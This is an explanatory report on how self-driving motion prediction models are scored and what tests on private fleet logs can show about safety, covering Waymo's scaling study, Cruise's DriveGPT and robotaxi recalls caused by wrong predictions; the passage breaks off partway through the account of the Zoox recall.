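# Testing self-driving prediction models on private fleet data: what it can and cannot show about safety

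## Prediction models, how they are scored, and what a safety claim needs

A prediction model is the part of a self-driving system that forecasts where other road users will move over the next few seconds. Engineers also call it a motion forecasting or trajectory prediction model. A car needs one because it cannot stop or swerve instantly, so it has to act on where a cyclist will be in three seconds as well as where the cyclist is now.

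Companies train and test these models mostly on driving logs, which record what a vehicle sensed and how it and nearby road users moved. Most of these logs are closed data, meaning that one operator holds them and outsiders have no access. When a company reports that its model predicts well, usually nobody else can rerun the test. Even if every log were public, a prediction score would still measure one component against a recording, whereas a safety claim is about a whole car on real roads.

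### Perception, prediction and planning

An automated driving system (ADS) is the whole system that drives the car. Engineers usually divide it into modules that run one after another. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this division to the DARPA Grand Challenges, US government races for driverless vehicles that began in 2004.

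Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar (laser range) points into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a track of where it has been. The prediction model extends those tracks into the future. The planner uses the predictions to choose the car's own path, and a controller converts that path into steering and braking. The cycle repeats as the car moves and the scene changes. Some recent systems train these modules together as one network, which makes the boundaries between them less distinct.

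A self-driving car may also have a monitoring channel that checks the outputs of its main channel. In the design described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), the monitor can approve a proposed manoeuvre, reject it or switch to a minimal-risk fallback, so a wrong prediction does not necessarily lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

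A prediction model usually takes as input the past tracks of nearby road users and a detailed map, which holds lanes and their attributes and sometimes the state of the traffic lights. In *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper that introduced a public dataset of the same name, the model receives five seconds of tracks, sampled ten times a second, and must forecast the next six seconds. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge, a public contest the robotaxi company runs on data it has released, the model receives one second of history and must forecast the next eight seconds for up to eight road users.

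A prediction model outputs a small set of possible paths for each road user, often six, with a probability for each. It needs several because the same past can lead to different futures. A car approaching a junction at 30 km/h, for example, may turn right or go straight. Wang and colleagues point out that a model restricted to one path tends to average such behaviours, which produces a route between the two that no driver would take.

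Driving logs suit prediction unusually well because they record what happened next. The tester hides everything in the log after a chosen moment, then compares the model's forecast with what the road users then did. No human has to label the outcome, so a fleet that drives all day produces training and test data all day. This is a large part of why operators' private logs are so valuable.

Most tests score the forecast for each road user separately, so they can miss forecasts that conflict. Suppose two cars approach a stretch of road with room for only one. A model may predict that each will go first, and each forecast may be reasonable alone, but they cannot both come true. Researchers call separate forecasts marginal predictions and forecasts for the whole scene joint predictions. A planner needs joint predictions because it has to find a path through all the traffic at once.

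### The four common scores

Suppose a model outputs K paths for one road user, and the hidden part of the recording has T time steps. Let d(k, t) be the distance in metres between path k and the true position at step t, and let p(k) be the probability the model gave path k. Let b be the path that ends closest to the true end point.

- Minimum final displacement error: minFDE = d(b, T). This is the distance by which the best path misses the true end point.
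- Minimum average displacement error: minADE = [d(b, 1) + d(b, 2) + … + d(b, T)] / T. This is the same path's average distance from the truth along the way.
- Miss rate = (number of road users with minFDE above 2 m) / (number of road users scored).
- Brier-minFDE = d(b, T) + (1 − p(b))². This is minFDE plus a penalty when the model gave its best path a low probability.

The tester averages the distance scores over all cases. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a software framework that brings several public datasets into one format, uses all four scores with K = 6.

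Scores with the same name are not always comparable. To calculate minADE, Argoverse 2 picks the path with the best end point and reports that path's average error. Waymo computes the average error of every path and reports the lowest, so its minADE for a given set of paths is never higher than Argoverse 2's. The two can differ because a path that follows the truth for five seconds and then veers off can have the lowest average error without having the best end point. The definition of a miss also varies. Waymo sets separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error, changes them with the length of the forecast, and halves them for anything that starts out slower than 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace.

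### A pedestrian at the kerb

An invented example shows how the scores differ. A pedestrian standing at the kerb walks 9 m across the road in six seconds. The model predicts six possible paths. The most likely path, with probability 0.70, has the pedestrian staying at the kerb, so it ends 9 m from the pedestrian's actual position. Another path, with probability 0.05, has the pedestrian crossing and ends only 0.8 m from the actual position.

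The minFDE over six paths is 0.8 m, which is a good result, and the case does not count as a miss because one of the paths ends within 2 m of the true endpoint. Brier-minFDE is 0.8 + (1 − 0.05)², or about 1.70. If the model had given the crossing a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.05, the score would have been about 0.80. The low probability therefore adds only about 0.9 to the score, and this penalty can never exceed 1, however far off the most likely path is. But a planner that acts on the most likely path would be using a prediction that is wrong by 9 m and shows the road clear.

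How bad this is depends on the planner. One that considers all six paths might slow down for a 5% chance of a pedestrian in the lane. Wang and colleagues' objection mainly concerns deterministic planners, which commit to a single forecast, and they suggest reporting the error of the most likely path. They also note that a model can spread its paths so widely that one nearly always lands close to the truth. This gives a low minADE but may make the car too cautious to move.

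The gap between best-path and single-path scores is also large in practice. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard of 21 December 2022, the winning entry in that year's challenge had an average final error of 1.36 m and a miss rate of 19% when allowed six paths, compared with 4.61 m and 60% when allowed one. These figures show how much a good score can depend on having six attempts, but they are not error rates for ordinary driving, because the dataset's makers deliberately picked difficult scenes.

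### What an average hides

Suppose a model's final error is 0.7 m in 9,999 out of 10,000 scenes and 20 m in the other one. Its mean error is 0.9999 × 0.7 + 0.0001 × 20, or about 0.702 m, which is about 2 mm more than if the error were 0.7 m in every scene.

A model's average error can improve while it fails more often. Suppose a second model has an ordinary error of 0.69 m but makes the same 20 m error in one scene out of 2,000. Its mean error is just under 0.700 m, so it ranks ahead of the first model despite having five times as many serious failures. The miss rate does not help much either, because one scene in 10,000 is 0.01% and the leaderboard above gives miss rates to the nearest whole per cent.

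The same failure is not negligible on the road. If a car meets one such scene a minute, it will meet a bad one about once every 167 hours, and a thousand cars driving at once will together meet about six an hour.

Feng and colleagues observe that straight driving dominates most datasets and argue that the rarer types of path can be more safety-critical. UniTraj therefore reports scores separately for turns, U-turns and other types of path, and also by difficulty, measured as the distance between the true end point and a simple extrapolation of the past track. Argoverse 2 goes further by selecting scenes for unusual objects, complicated maps and interactions with the recording car. Both methods make rare failures easier to find, but neither measures how often those failures happen on the road, and selecting for difficulty deliberately distorts that frequency.

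### What a clean record can support

A tester can count failures instead of averaging errors. This requires a definition of failure, such as a final error above some limit or a collision in simulation. The tester then runs n cases and, at best, sees no failures.

Suppose the true chance of failure in each case is p, and the cases are independent. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

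(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might assume its risk was zero. If a prediction model has no failures in 10,000 scenes, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000. A bound of one in a million requires three million scenes without a failure. The one-in-10,000 failure described above would have a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 scenes.

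The 95% means that if the failure rate were worse than the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, the tester has to start with beliefs about the failure rate and update them using the results, which is the Bayesian method.

Independence is the more demanding condition. It requires that the result of one case says nothing about the result of the next, once the failure rate is fixed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of what happens otherwise. Let x be the overall chance of failure and λ the chance that one failure follows directly on another. The chance of n clean results is then

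(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, this reduces to the independent case, (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ is 1, it is 1 − x for any n, so tests after the first add nothing.

If a system's failure rate is one in a thousand and its failures are independent, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests with no failures, as the rule of three implies. If failures come in runs, with λ = 0.9, the average run is ten failures long and that chance rises to about 74%. The 3,000 tests then provide roughly as much evidence as 300 independent ones. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic".

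Driving data are clustered, and Salako and Muhammad note that they can cluster by route and by weather. Argoverse 2 cuts its 11-second scenes from 30-second logs without overlap, but two scenes can still come from the same 30 seconds of traffic. An operator with a hundred million scenes from a few thousand streets has much less evidence than a hundred million independent scenes would provide, and outsiders who cannot see the logs cannot work out how much less.

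The failure rate also has to stay constant while the evidence accumulates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that developers typically update self-driving cars during road testing, so the early and late miles are driven with different software. It says a constant rate may still be a first approximation, for example when separate safety subsystems keep the whole car's failure rate low and steady while the learned components change.

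### Four steps from a score to a safety claim

A company with an excellent score on its own logs has to establish four further things before the score supports a claim that the car is safe:

1. The test data represent the road.
2. The score captures the errors that matter.
3. The whole car behaves well given the predictions.
4. The result holds for the released software and the places where it drives.

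To represent the road, a test set needs the right proportions of each type of scene as well as enough variety. Software engineers call the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use its operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to driving, and defines the probability of failure per scenario as the total probability, under that profile, of all the scenarios in which the car fails. The same faults can therefore give very different failure rates under different profiles. If a model fails in 10% of roadworks scenes and nowhere else, and roadworks make up 1% of the scenes the car meets, it fails in one scene in 1,000. A test set with only 0.1% roadworks would put the rate at one in 10,000. A test set with a higher share of hard scenes than the road has would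 overestimate the failure rate. Testers can still use such a set to estimate the true rate if they know how common each type of scene is on the road and reweight the results, and a fleet operator is better placed than anyone to know this.

Most test sets are also in-distribution, which means the test cases come from the same source as the training data. Argoverse 2, for instance, splits one pool of scenes at random into training, validation and test portions. Out-of-distribution cases differ from the training data, for example because they come from another city, were recorded with a different lidar, were selected by another rule or involve drivers with other habits. An in-distribution test shows that the model has learned more than the particular scenes in its training set, but it cannot show that the pool resembles driving conditions on the road.

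Wang and colleagues give the clearest example of why some prediction errors matter more than others. A forecast that is several metres wrong about a car turning away may have no consequences, while an error of the same size about a car cutting across the planned path can lead to a crash. Distance scores count both errors equally. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes in its survey of metrics an alternative that weights each error by how strongly the forecast affects the planner's costs. Wang and colleagues report that such scores are not yet standard.

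A miss rate also combines errors that have different consequences. The car may brake unnecessarily if the model wrongly expects a pedestrian to cross, but it may injure someone if the model wrongly expects the pedestrian to stay. Salako and Muhammad studied a similar loss of detail in records of a safety monitor, which can raise a false alarm or overlook a danger. They compared how much failure-free operation was needed to restore 95% confidence after a single failure. In one comparison, distinguishing the two types of failure raised the requirement about a thousandfold. Under weaker starting assumptions, no amount of failure-free operation was enough. Analysts who used the coarser record could be far too optimistic while believing they were being cautious.

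Most prediction tests are open-loop, so they do not measure whether the whole car behaves well. An open-loop test compares a model's predictions with a recording, so the predictions cannot change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the car acts on the model's outputs and the scene changes in response. (Closed-loop testing is unrelated to closed data, and operators often run open-loop tests on closed data.) A recording contains only the future that followed from what the recording car did. If that car had braked earlier, the driver behind and the pedestrian ahead might have moved differently, but the log does not show how.

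Open-loop tests also miss effects that build up from one moment to the next. A forecast that flips between "will yield" and "will not yield" several times a second may have a low average error and still make the car brake and release in a way that confuses other road users. The usual benchmarks supply cleaned-up tracks, while a model on the road has to work with whatever the car's perception system has just produced, including objects it has lost or confused with one another. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which open-loop scores predicted closed-loop driving performance poorly. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge the same gap in their own field, as their examples do not yet include a calibrated way to convert a component's error rate into a figure for the whole vehicle, such as risk per hour.

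The last step is to show that a test result still applies at a later time or in a new place. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. An ODD doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, so two cities can both fall within it and still have very different mixtures of traffic. Feng and colleagues found that prediction models lose considerable accuracy when moved from one dataset to another. Software also changes. Salako and Muhammad's basic results apply only between significant updates and between changes in driving conditions, unless the analyst adds a model of the change. A company that tests a model in March, retrains it in May and starts driving in a new city in June needs to argue why the March result still applies.

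Evidence for one of these steps does not make up for a lack of evidence for another. For example, ten times as many logs may strengthen the case that the data represent real driving conditions, but they do not test the planner.

### Reproducibility and generalisation

Reproducibility means that others can repeat a test and get the same result. Generalisation means that the result holds in other settings, such as on other roads or with other sensors. People often confuse the two when they argue about closed data, but a result can have either property without the other.

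A public benchmark lets other groups reproduce results. Waymo's challenge withholds the true futures of its test scenes and allows registered teams to submit predictions up to three times in 30 days, so rival groups can compare models on equal terms. A result on the benchmark may still not hold in another city. Repeating a test also does not make a weak measure better, since every laboratory that scored the pedestrian at the kerb would report 0.8 m.

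Results from a private test may well generalise better than those from a public dataset. An operator with logs from many cities, seasons and sensor versions can hold out a whole city, train on the others and measure the loss on the held-out city, at a scale no public dataset allows. If it does this carefully, the result may be the best available forecast of how the model will do in a new place. Outsiders still have to trust the company about which scenes went into the test, what counted as a failure, and whether it ran other tests it chose not to publish.

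## Waymo's 2025 scaling study on private driving logs

In June 2025 Waymo published one of the largest tests of prediction models on private data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports how predictions improve as a model grows and trains on more of Waymo's driving logs.

Waymo researchers had worked from private logs before. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving model on 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving with no real collisions. They found that a model that only imitated human drivers could still get stuck behind parked cars or hit them. In *MultiPath*, Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) tested a model that forecasts several weighted paths on a mixture of datasets, including benchmarks for which other groups had published results. The 2025 study used about 300 times as much driving as *ChauffeurNet*.

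### How the model predicts

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it builds a forecast one small piece at a time, as they do with text. It takes in five seconds of tracks, the road layout and the recent state of the traffic lights. It then forecasts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, one of which can be the recording car.

Each piece, or token, is a small correction to a road user's motion, which the model chooses from a fixed list:

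next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + correction

A car that covered 5 m in the last step covers another 5 m if the correction is zero, and 4 m if the correction is 1 m backwards. The model produces 176 tokens per forecast, or 22 for each road user, which implies that each step lasts half a second.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token for each road user, based on what all eight have done so far. It picks the eight tokens separately, but from the next step on, each road user's forecast depends on the others' moves. The model therefore makes joint predictions. For example, if two cars approach a gap wide enough for one, both may start forward, but one can give way half a second later.

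The model is trained to lower its loss, which at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the movement that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

### The logs

Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 59.8 million 30-second segments from nearly six million separate runs. They report a total of 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all driven manually by Waymo's safety drivers. The researchers excluded any driving that was fully or partly autonomous to keep the data quality high.

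They also removed duplicates and filtered the segments to make the data "valid, interesting and diverse". The remaining data includes dense streets in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as well as freeways, roadworks and encounters with emergency vehicles. They do not report how much of each it contains.

The researchers made training examples by sliding a 16-second window (five seconds of history and 11 of future) along each segment in steps of 1.5 seconds. This produced 541 million examples, but consecutive examples share 14.5 of their 16 seconds, so the number of independent examples is far smaller.

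### Dividing a fixed computing budget

A larger model has more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and needs more arithmetic for each example. With a fixed computing budget, researchers can therefore train a larger model only on fewer examples. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven budgets spanning more than a hundredfold range. For each budget, they plotted final loss against model size and fitted a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point marks the best size. They found the best number of examples in the same way.

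The best model size N and the best number of examples D grew with the computing budget C as follows:

- N ∝ C^0.63
- D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times as much computing, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues say that model size should therefore grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data, which is roughly the ratio of the two exponents. The exponents have error ranges of ±0.08 and ±0.06, so the ratio could be from about 1.1 to 1.9. They also found that the best prediction model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same amount of computing, which helps because the prediction model has to run on the car's own computer.

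The lowest loss at each budget fell as a power law, so multiplying the budget by a given factor always cut the loss by about the same proportion. The fit improved when the researchers added a constant:

loss = a × C^b + constant, with b below zero

The constant is a floor that more computing cannot lower. It might reflect how unpredictable traffic is, in which case these models may be approaching the best possible performance. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it comes instead from the limited amount of data, the overlap between examples and the simple description of the scene that the models receive, but they leave the question open.

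Open-loop scores improved along with the loss. The researchers sampled 64 futures for each scene, merged them into 12 paths per road user, and calculated minADE and a second score that weights each path's error by its probability. Both errors fell as the budget grew, but they caution that their range of budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for these scores.

In another experiment, Waymo's researchers sampled between 8 and 1,024 possible futures from the same model and reduced each set to six paths. More samples improved the scores up to a point, and a small model with many samples could match a larger one with few. Published scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many samples each model drew and whether a moving car would have time to draw that many.

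### The closed-loop test

Baniodeh and colleagues then had the models drive in simulation. They briefly trained each model further to plan a path for one car along a given route. Some of the surrounding road users replayed their recorded movements, and the rest were simulated ones that had learned to imitate real road users and could react to the car.

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths. A selection rule scored each path on its average closeness to the others, with a bonus for progress along the route, and the car followed the highest-scoring path until the model planned again. The researchers adjusted the bonus for each model so that all of them drove about equally assertively.

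A run counted as a failure if any of these things happened:

- The car made significantly more progress than the human driver had.
- It made significantly less progress than the human driver had.
- It caused a collision.

The number of failures fell as training compute grew, following a curve of the same shape as the loss and also approaching a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. Several earlier studies had found otherwise, and they attribute this to those studies comparing models of different designs, while their own changed only the scale.

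This result is useful to engineers, but the failure count mainly measures how closely the car imitated a human. A car that slows down for a hazard the human driver missed may fail for making too little progress, while one that passes a cyclist too closely at the human driver's pace fails only if it hits something. The researchers do not state how many scenarios they ran, what "significantly" means or how many of the failures were collisions. Most of the improvement could have come from matching the human driver's progress more closely, with little change in the number of collisions.

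The researchers also appear to have counted failures on the same scenarios they used to adjust the progress bonus. Because they adjusted only one setting per model, this probably made little difference, but counting failures on a separate set would have removed the doubt.

### The case for private logs

The first reason to test on private logs is their size. If a dangerous event happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, a log of 447,000 hours should contain about 45 cases. A log of 30,000 hours, the size of an earlier research dataset that Baniodeh and colleagues cite, should contain about three, too few to distinguish a model that handles the event from one that does not.

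An operator can also collect new examples of rare events, whereas a public dataset is fixed when it is released. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 12 people who work with safety data in the self-driving industry. Some companies can remotely instruct their cars to save particular situations, such as overtaking in a tunnel, when they occur.

Private logs also come from the same sensors, and often the same streets, that the operator's cars will use. A public dataset may differ in sensor noise, map format and the rules for what counts as a cyclist, so a model's score on it partly reflects how well the model handles those differences. None of the people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed reported using outside safety-critical data to design their vehicles. The interviewees used public datasets mainly for benchmarks, training and publicity.

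These are reasons to test on private logs, and they would still hold if the operator published the logs. One reason companies give for secrecy is privacy, since street recordings contain faces, homes and daily routines of people who never agreed to appear in them. But the people interviewed regarded privacy as a manageable problem, and many of their companies already blur faces. Privacy is an even weaker objection to publishing data for prediction tests, because the inputs to Waymo's model were positions, speeds, box sizes and road lines, with no images. Tracks can still reveal where somebody lives, but an operator could shift or remove the locations.

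Cost and competition are more serious obstacles. Finding the dangerous moments in a huge amount of data takes specialist tools and a lot of labour, and a company that publishes those scenes gives its rivals the benefit of that work. The chosen scenes may also reveal where the company's models fail, how its unreleased sensors work and who might be liable for a crash. The interviews were specifically about crash and near-crash data, and 12 people recruited through the researchers' own contacts cannot represent the whole industry. Still, their account explains why a company might publish a scaling curve but keep its test scenes secret.

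### What a reader can infer from a hidden test set

The comparisons between models are the most informative part of Waymo's study. Waymo tested all 84 models, which shared the same basic design, on the same validation scenes, so any unusually easy or badly labelled scenes were the same for every model. The general pattern also has some outside support from *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which found a similar trend on public Waymo data. However, the better-scoring models in that study still often registered the critical vehicle too late in simulated near-collisions.

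Even a ranking can depend on what is in the test set. Suppose a larger model fails in 1% of ordinary scenes, compared with 2% for a smaller one, but fails in 15% of scenes with emergency vehicles, compared with 10%. If emergency vehicles appear in 5% of the test scenes, the larger model fails less often overall (1.7% against 2.4%). If they appear in half of the scenes, it fails more often (8% against 6%). An outsider who does not know the mix of scenes cannot rule out such a reversal. Baniodeh and colleagues partly address this by showing that the loss fell for the recording car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, each measured separately, but they do not break down the results by type of scene.

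Nobody outside Waymo can convert the closed-loop failure count into a rate per mile, because the researchers do not publish the mix of scenarios. They chose interesting and varied scenarios, which are probably harder than ordinary driving.

The study also does not show how well the models handle rare events. The logs include encounters with emergency vehicles, but their presence does not show how many the researchers held back for testing or how the models handled them. Baniodeh and colleagues note that less interesting driving, such as going straight, dominates the data.

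The paper also does not describe how the researchers separated the validation data from the training data. Each run supplied about ten segments on average, so if they split the data by segment, a validation scene could come from the same few minutes of traffic as a training scene, and the test would be easier than it looks. Holding out whole runs or whole cities would be stricter. An operator could state in one sentence which method it used, without releasing any data.

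Outsiders cannot confirm how much driving the study used. Multiplying 59.8 million segments by 30 seconds gives about 498,000 hours, but the paper's table gives 447,000, 10% less. The paper's abstract and Waymo's public summary both round the figure to 500,000. A full segment holds ten windows, so there should be 598 million examples, but there are 541 million, also about 10% fewer. Some segments may have been shorter than 30 seconds, or a filter may have removed part of the data, but only Waymo can confirm the reason.

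The table also lists 373 billion "agents", or about 6,200 for each 30-second segment. That makes sense only if the researchers counted each road user many times, perhaps once per frame. These unclear figures are too minor to cast doubt on the scaling results, but they show how little an outsider can check.

Drawing conclusions about the safety of a released car from the study is a much larger step. In the public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo wrote that the closed-loop results suggest "real-world AV performance can be improved by increasing training data and compute". That hypothesis is reasonable, but the study did not test it in real-world driving. Its models also drove without the rest of Waymo's system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path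 the main system proposes. Such a layer might catch many of the failures in the study, but faults in perception could add others that the study never tested.

### Human drivers in the logs, no drivers in the cars

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but every mile in the study had a human driver. This matters partly because a driver affects how other people on the road behave. A human driver may wave a pedestrian across, edge forward to claim a gap or hesitate in a way that others understand. The logs record how people responded to that driver, and they may respond differently to a car with no one in the driver's seat.

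A self-driving car's own small mistakes can also put it in positions that a careful human driver would rarely reach, so logs of good driving contain few examples of how to recover. The closed-loop test partly addresses this, because the model's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. But the simulated road users learned by imitation, presumably from similar logs, and some of the traffic only replayed a recording, a method Waymo has called "insufficient".

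Six months after the study, Waymo wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it had once relied heavily on manual driving data but that its driverless mileage now far exceeded its manual mileage. It added that no amount of manual driving or simulation could reproduce the situations its cars meet when they operate without a human driver. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since few rivals have comparable driverless experience. But anyone who accepts it can hardly treat a test on 5.6 million manually driven miles as strong evidence about driverless cars. By August 2026 Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, over 35 times as many as the study used.

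### Cruise's DriveGPT and a public test

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published a more open study six months before Waymo's. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2024) trained a similar model on 120 million private segments of human driving from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. They tested it on Cruise's own data and on Waymo's public motion dataset, where other groups had already reported scores.

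The private test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and Huang and colleagues reported only relative scores. They set the scores of a model trained on 2.2 million segments to 1. With 120 million segments, the relative collision rate was 0.196, about 80% lower, but this ratio doesn't reveal the absolute rates. The models' planned paths could have led to collisions 10% of the time for the first model and about 2% for the second, or 0.1% and about 0.02%.

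For the public test, the researchers trained one version of DriveGPT only on the public data and another on Cruise's private data first, then on the public data. The table shows how much the private data helped in each test.

| Measure | Private test: 120 million segments instead of 2.2 million | Public test: private training added |
|---|---|---|
| minADE | 51% lower | 0.7% lower |
| minFDE | 57% lower | 0.7% lower |
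| Miss rate | 68% lower | 2.8% lower |
| Off-road rate | 80% lower | not reported |
| Collision rate | 80% lower | not reported |

The two columns measure slightly different things. In the private test the model planned the car's own path, while in the public one it predicted the movements of other road users. Both versions in the public test had also trained on the public data, which left less to gain. Huang and colleagues report that the two datasets differ greatly in their paths, sensor noise and definitions. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a large gain on a company's own logs will carry over to someone else's.

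On the public test, DriveGPT had the lowest minADE and minFDE in the researchers' comparison, but it did worse than most of its competitors on soft mAP, which depends on giving the right paths high probabilities. None of the reported private scores could have shown this weakness. Huang and colleagues trace the low soft mAP score to small errors that build up as the model multiplies probabilities over many steps. A planner that relies on those probabilities could misjudge a case like the pedestrian at the kerb.

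Pairing private training with a public test only partly solves the problem. Other groups can compare their models with DriveGPT on the same scenes, but they cannot repeat its private training or inspect the logs behind the 80% fall in collisions. The public result also comes from a version that Cruise's researchers adapted to Waymo's data, with a different, open-source component for processing the scene. A third version, with 8 million parameters, drove a real car. Huang and colleagues provide examples and a video of that drive but no failure rate.

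## Four robotaxi recalls for wrong predictions, 2022 to 2025

When a robotaxi company recalls its software, it has to describe the defect in public. In four recalls between 2022 and 2025, Cruise (twice), Waymo and Amazon-owned Zoox traced a crash at least partly to a wrong prediction. Their filings are among the few public accounts of how prediction models fail on the road.

In these recalls, the companies owned all the cars and had already replaced the software when they filed the required form with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. No car went back to a workshop, so the filings served mainly as public notices.

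### Cruise, June 2022: a speeding car in a right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began an unprotected left turn, where a car has a green light but no green arrow and must find a gap in oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the system predicted that the other car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped in the junction. The other driver then moved out of the turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

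The filing does not mention injuries, but *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that two people were hurt. The police found the other driver most at fault.

Templeton (2022), in *Cruise ‘Recalls’ Robotaxis After Crash, But The Recall Is The Wrong Mechanism*, suggests that Cruise's system had probably made an earlier mistake: it predicted that the other car would slow down for its turn, leaving the Cruise car enough time to go first. He adds that the other driver may always have meant to go straight and may have been trying to avoid the Cruise car after it stopped in the junction. If so, the Cruise car's braking helped cause the movement its model failed to predict. An open-loop test could not show this, because it uses a fixed recording.

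The software release had been in use for three weeks when the crash happened. Cruise then switched off unprotected left turns across the fleet and reduced its service area. It released an update on 6 July, 33 days after the crash, and gradually brought the turns back. Cruise stated that the updated system would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, but it did not describe the test behind this claim. Any such test has to assume how the other driver would have responded to a Cruise car that behaved differently.

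### Cruise, March 2023: a bus that hid its own front

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. The bus slowed within a few seconds, but the system calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward. It predicted that the rear section would follow, so the car braked too late.

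Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* put the impact at about 10 mph, reported no injuries, and called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". The system went wrong because it recognised that the bus could bend and gave its estimate of the hidden front section more weight than the visible movement of the rear. With a simpler model that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle, the car might have braked in time.

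Cruise had introduced the faulty code in an update on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It installed new software on all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and determined that the problem "would not recur". The filing doesn't describe any test. In its public account, Cruise wrote that it had tested and validated the new software, and that "extensive simulation" showed that similar incidents were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. It continued to evaluate the software until 29 March, when the whole fleet was already using it.

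Cruise also pointed out that it had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind, but the faulty code was present only in the last ten weeks of that driving. Templeton reports that Cruise had already covered about 300,000 driverless miles by September 2022, so at least that many provide no evidence about the fault. A more useful denominator would be the number of times a car with the faulty code had followed an articulated bus whose front it could not see. Cruise did not publish that number, although it noted that its cars met articulated buses every day.

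### Waymo, December 2023: a pickup facing backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

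Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion, without giving the prediction itself. The model may have expected the pickup to move in the direction its body or wheels were pointing, but the form's field for the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported". Waymo's public statement, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), adds only that the persistent mismatch between the angles of the two vehicles led to the error.

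The recall covers 444 vehicles and all driverless software from March 2022 until the fix, a period that began almost 21 months before the collisions. Waymo updates its software regularly, so the weakness may have been present in many releases. The company began installing the fix nine days after the collisions and finished 32 days after them, on 12 January 2024. It described the fix as rigorously tested but gave no details. Neither its filing nor its public statement mentions any limit on where or how the cars drove before they were updated, such as Cruise's suspension of unprotected left turns in 2022.

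### Zoox, April 2025: a car that stopped

On 8 April 2025 an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car that had approached its lane from the side. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes a problem that arises above 40 mph, when a vehicle edges out of a driveway and then stops. The system may make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will continue into the robotaxi's lane, and then plan a path that leaves too little time to respond if the vehicle stops instead.

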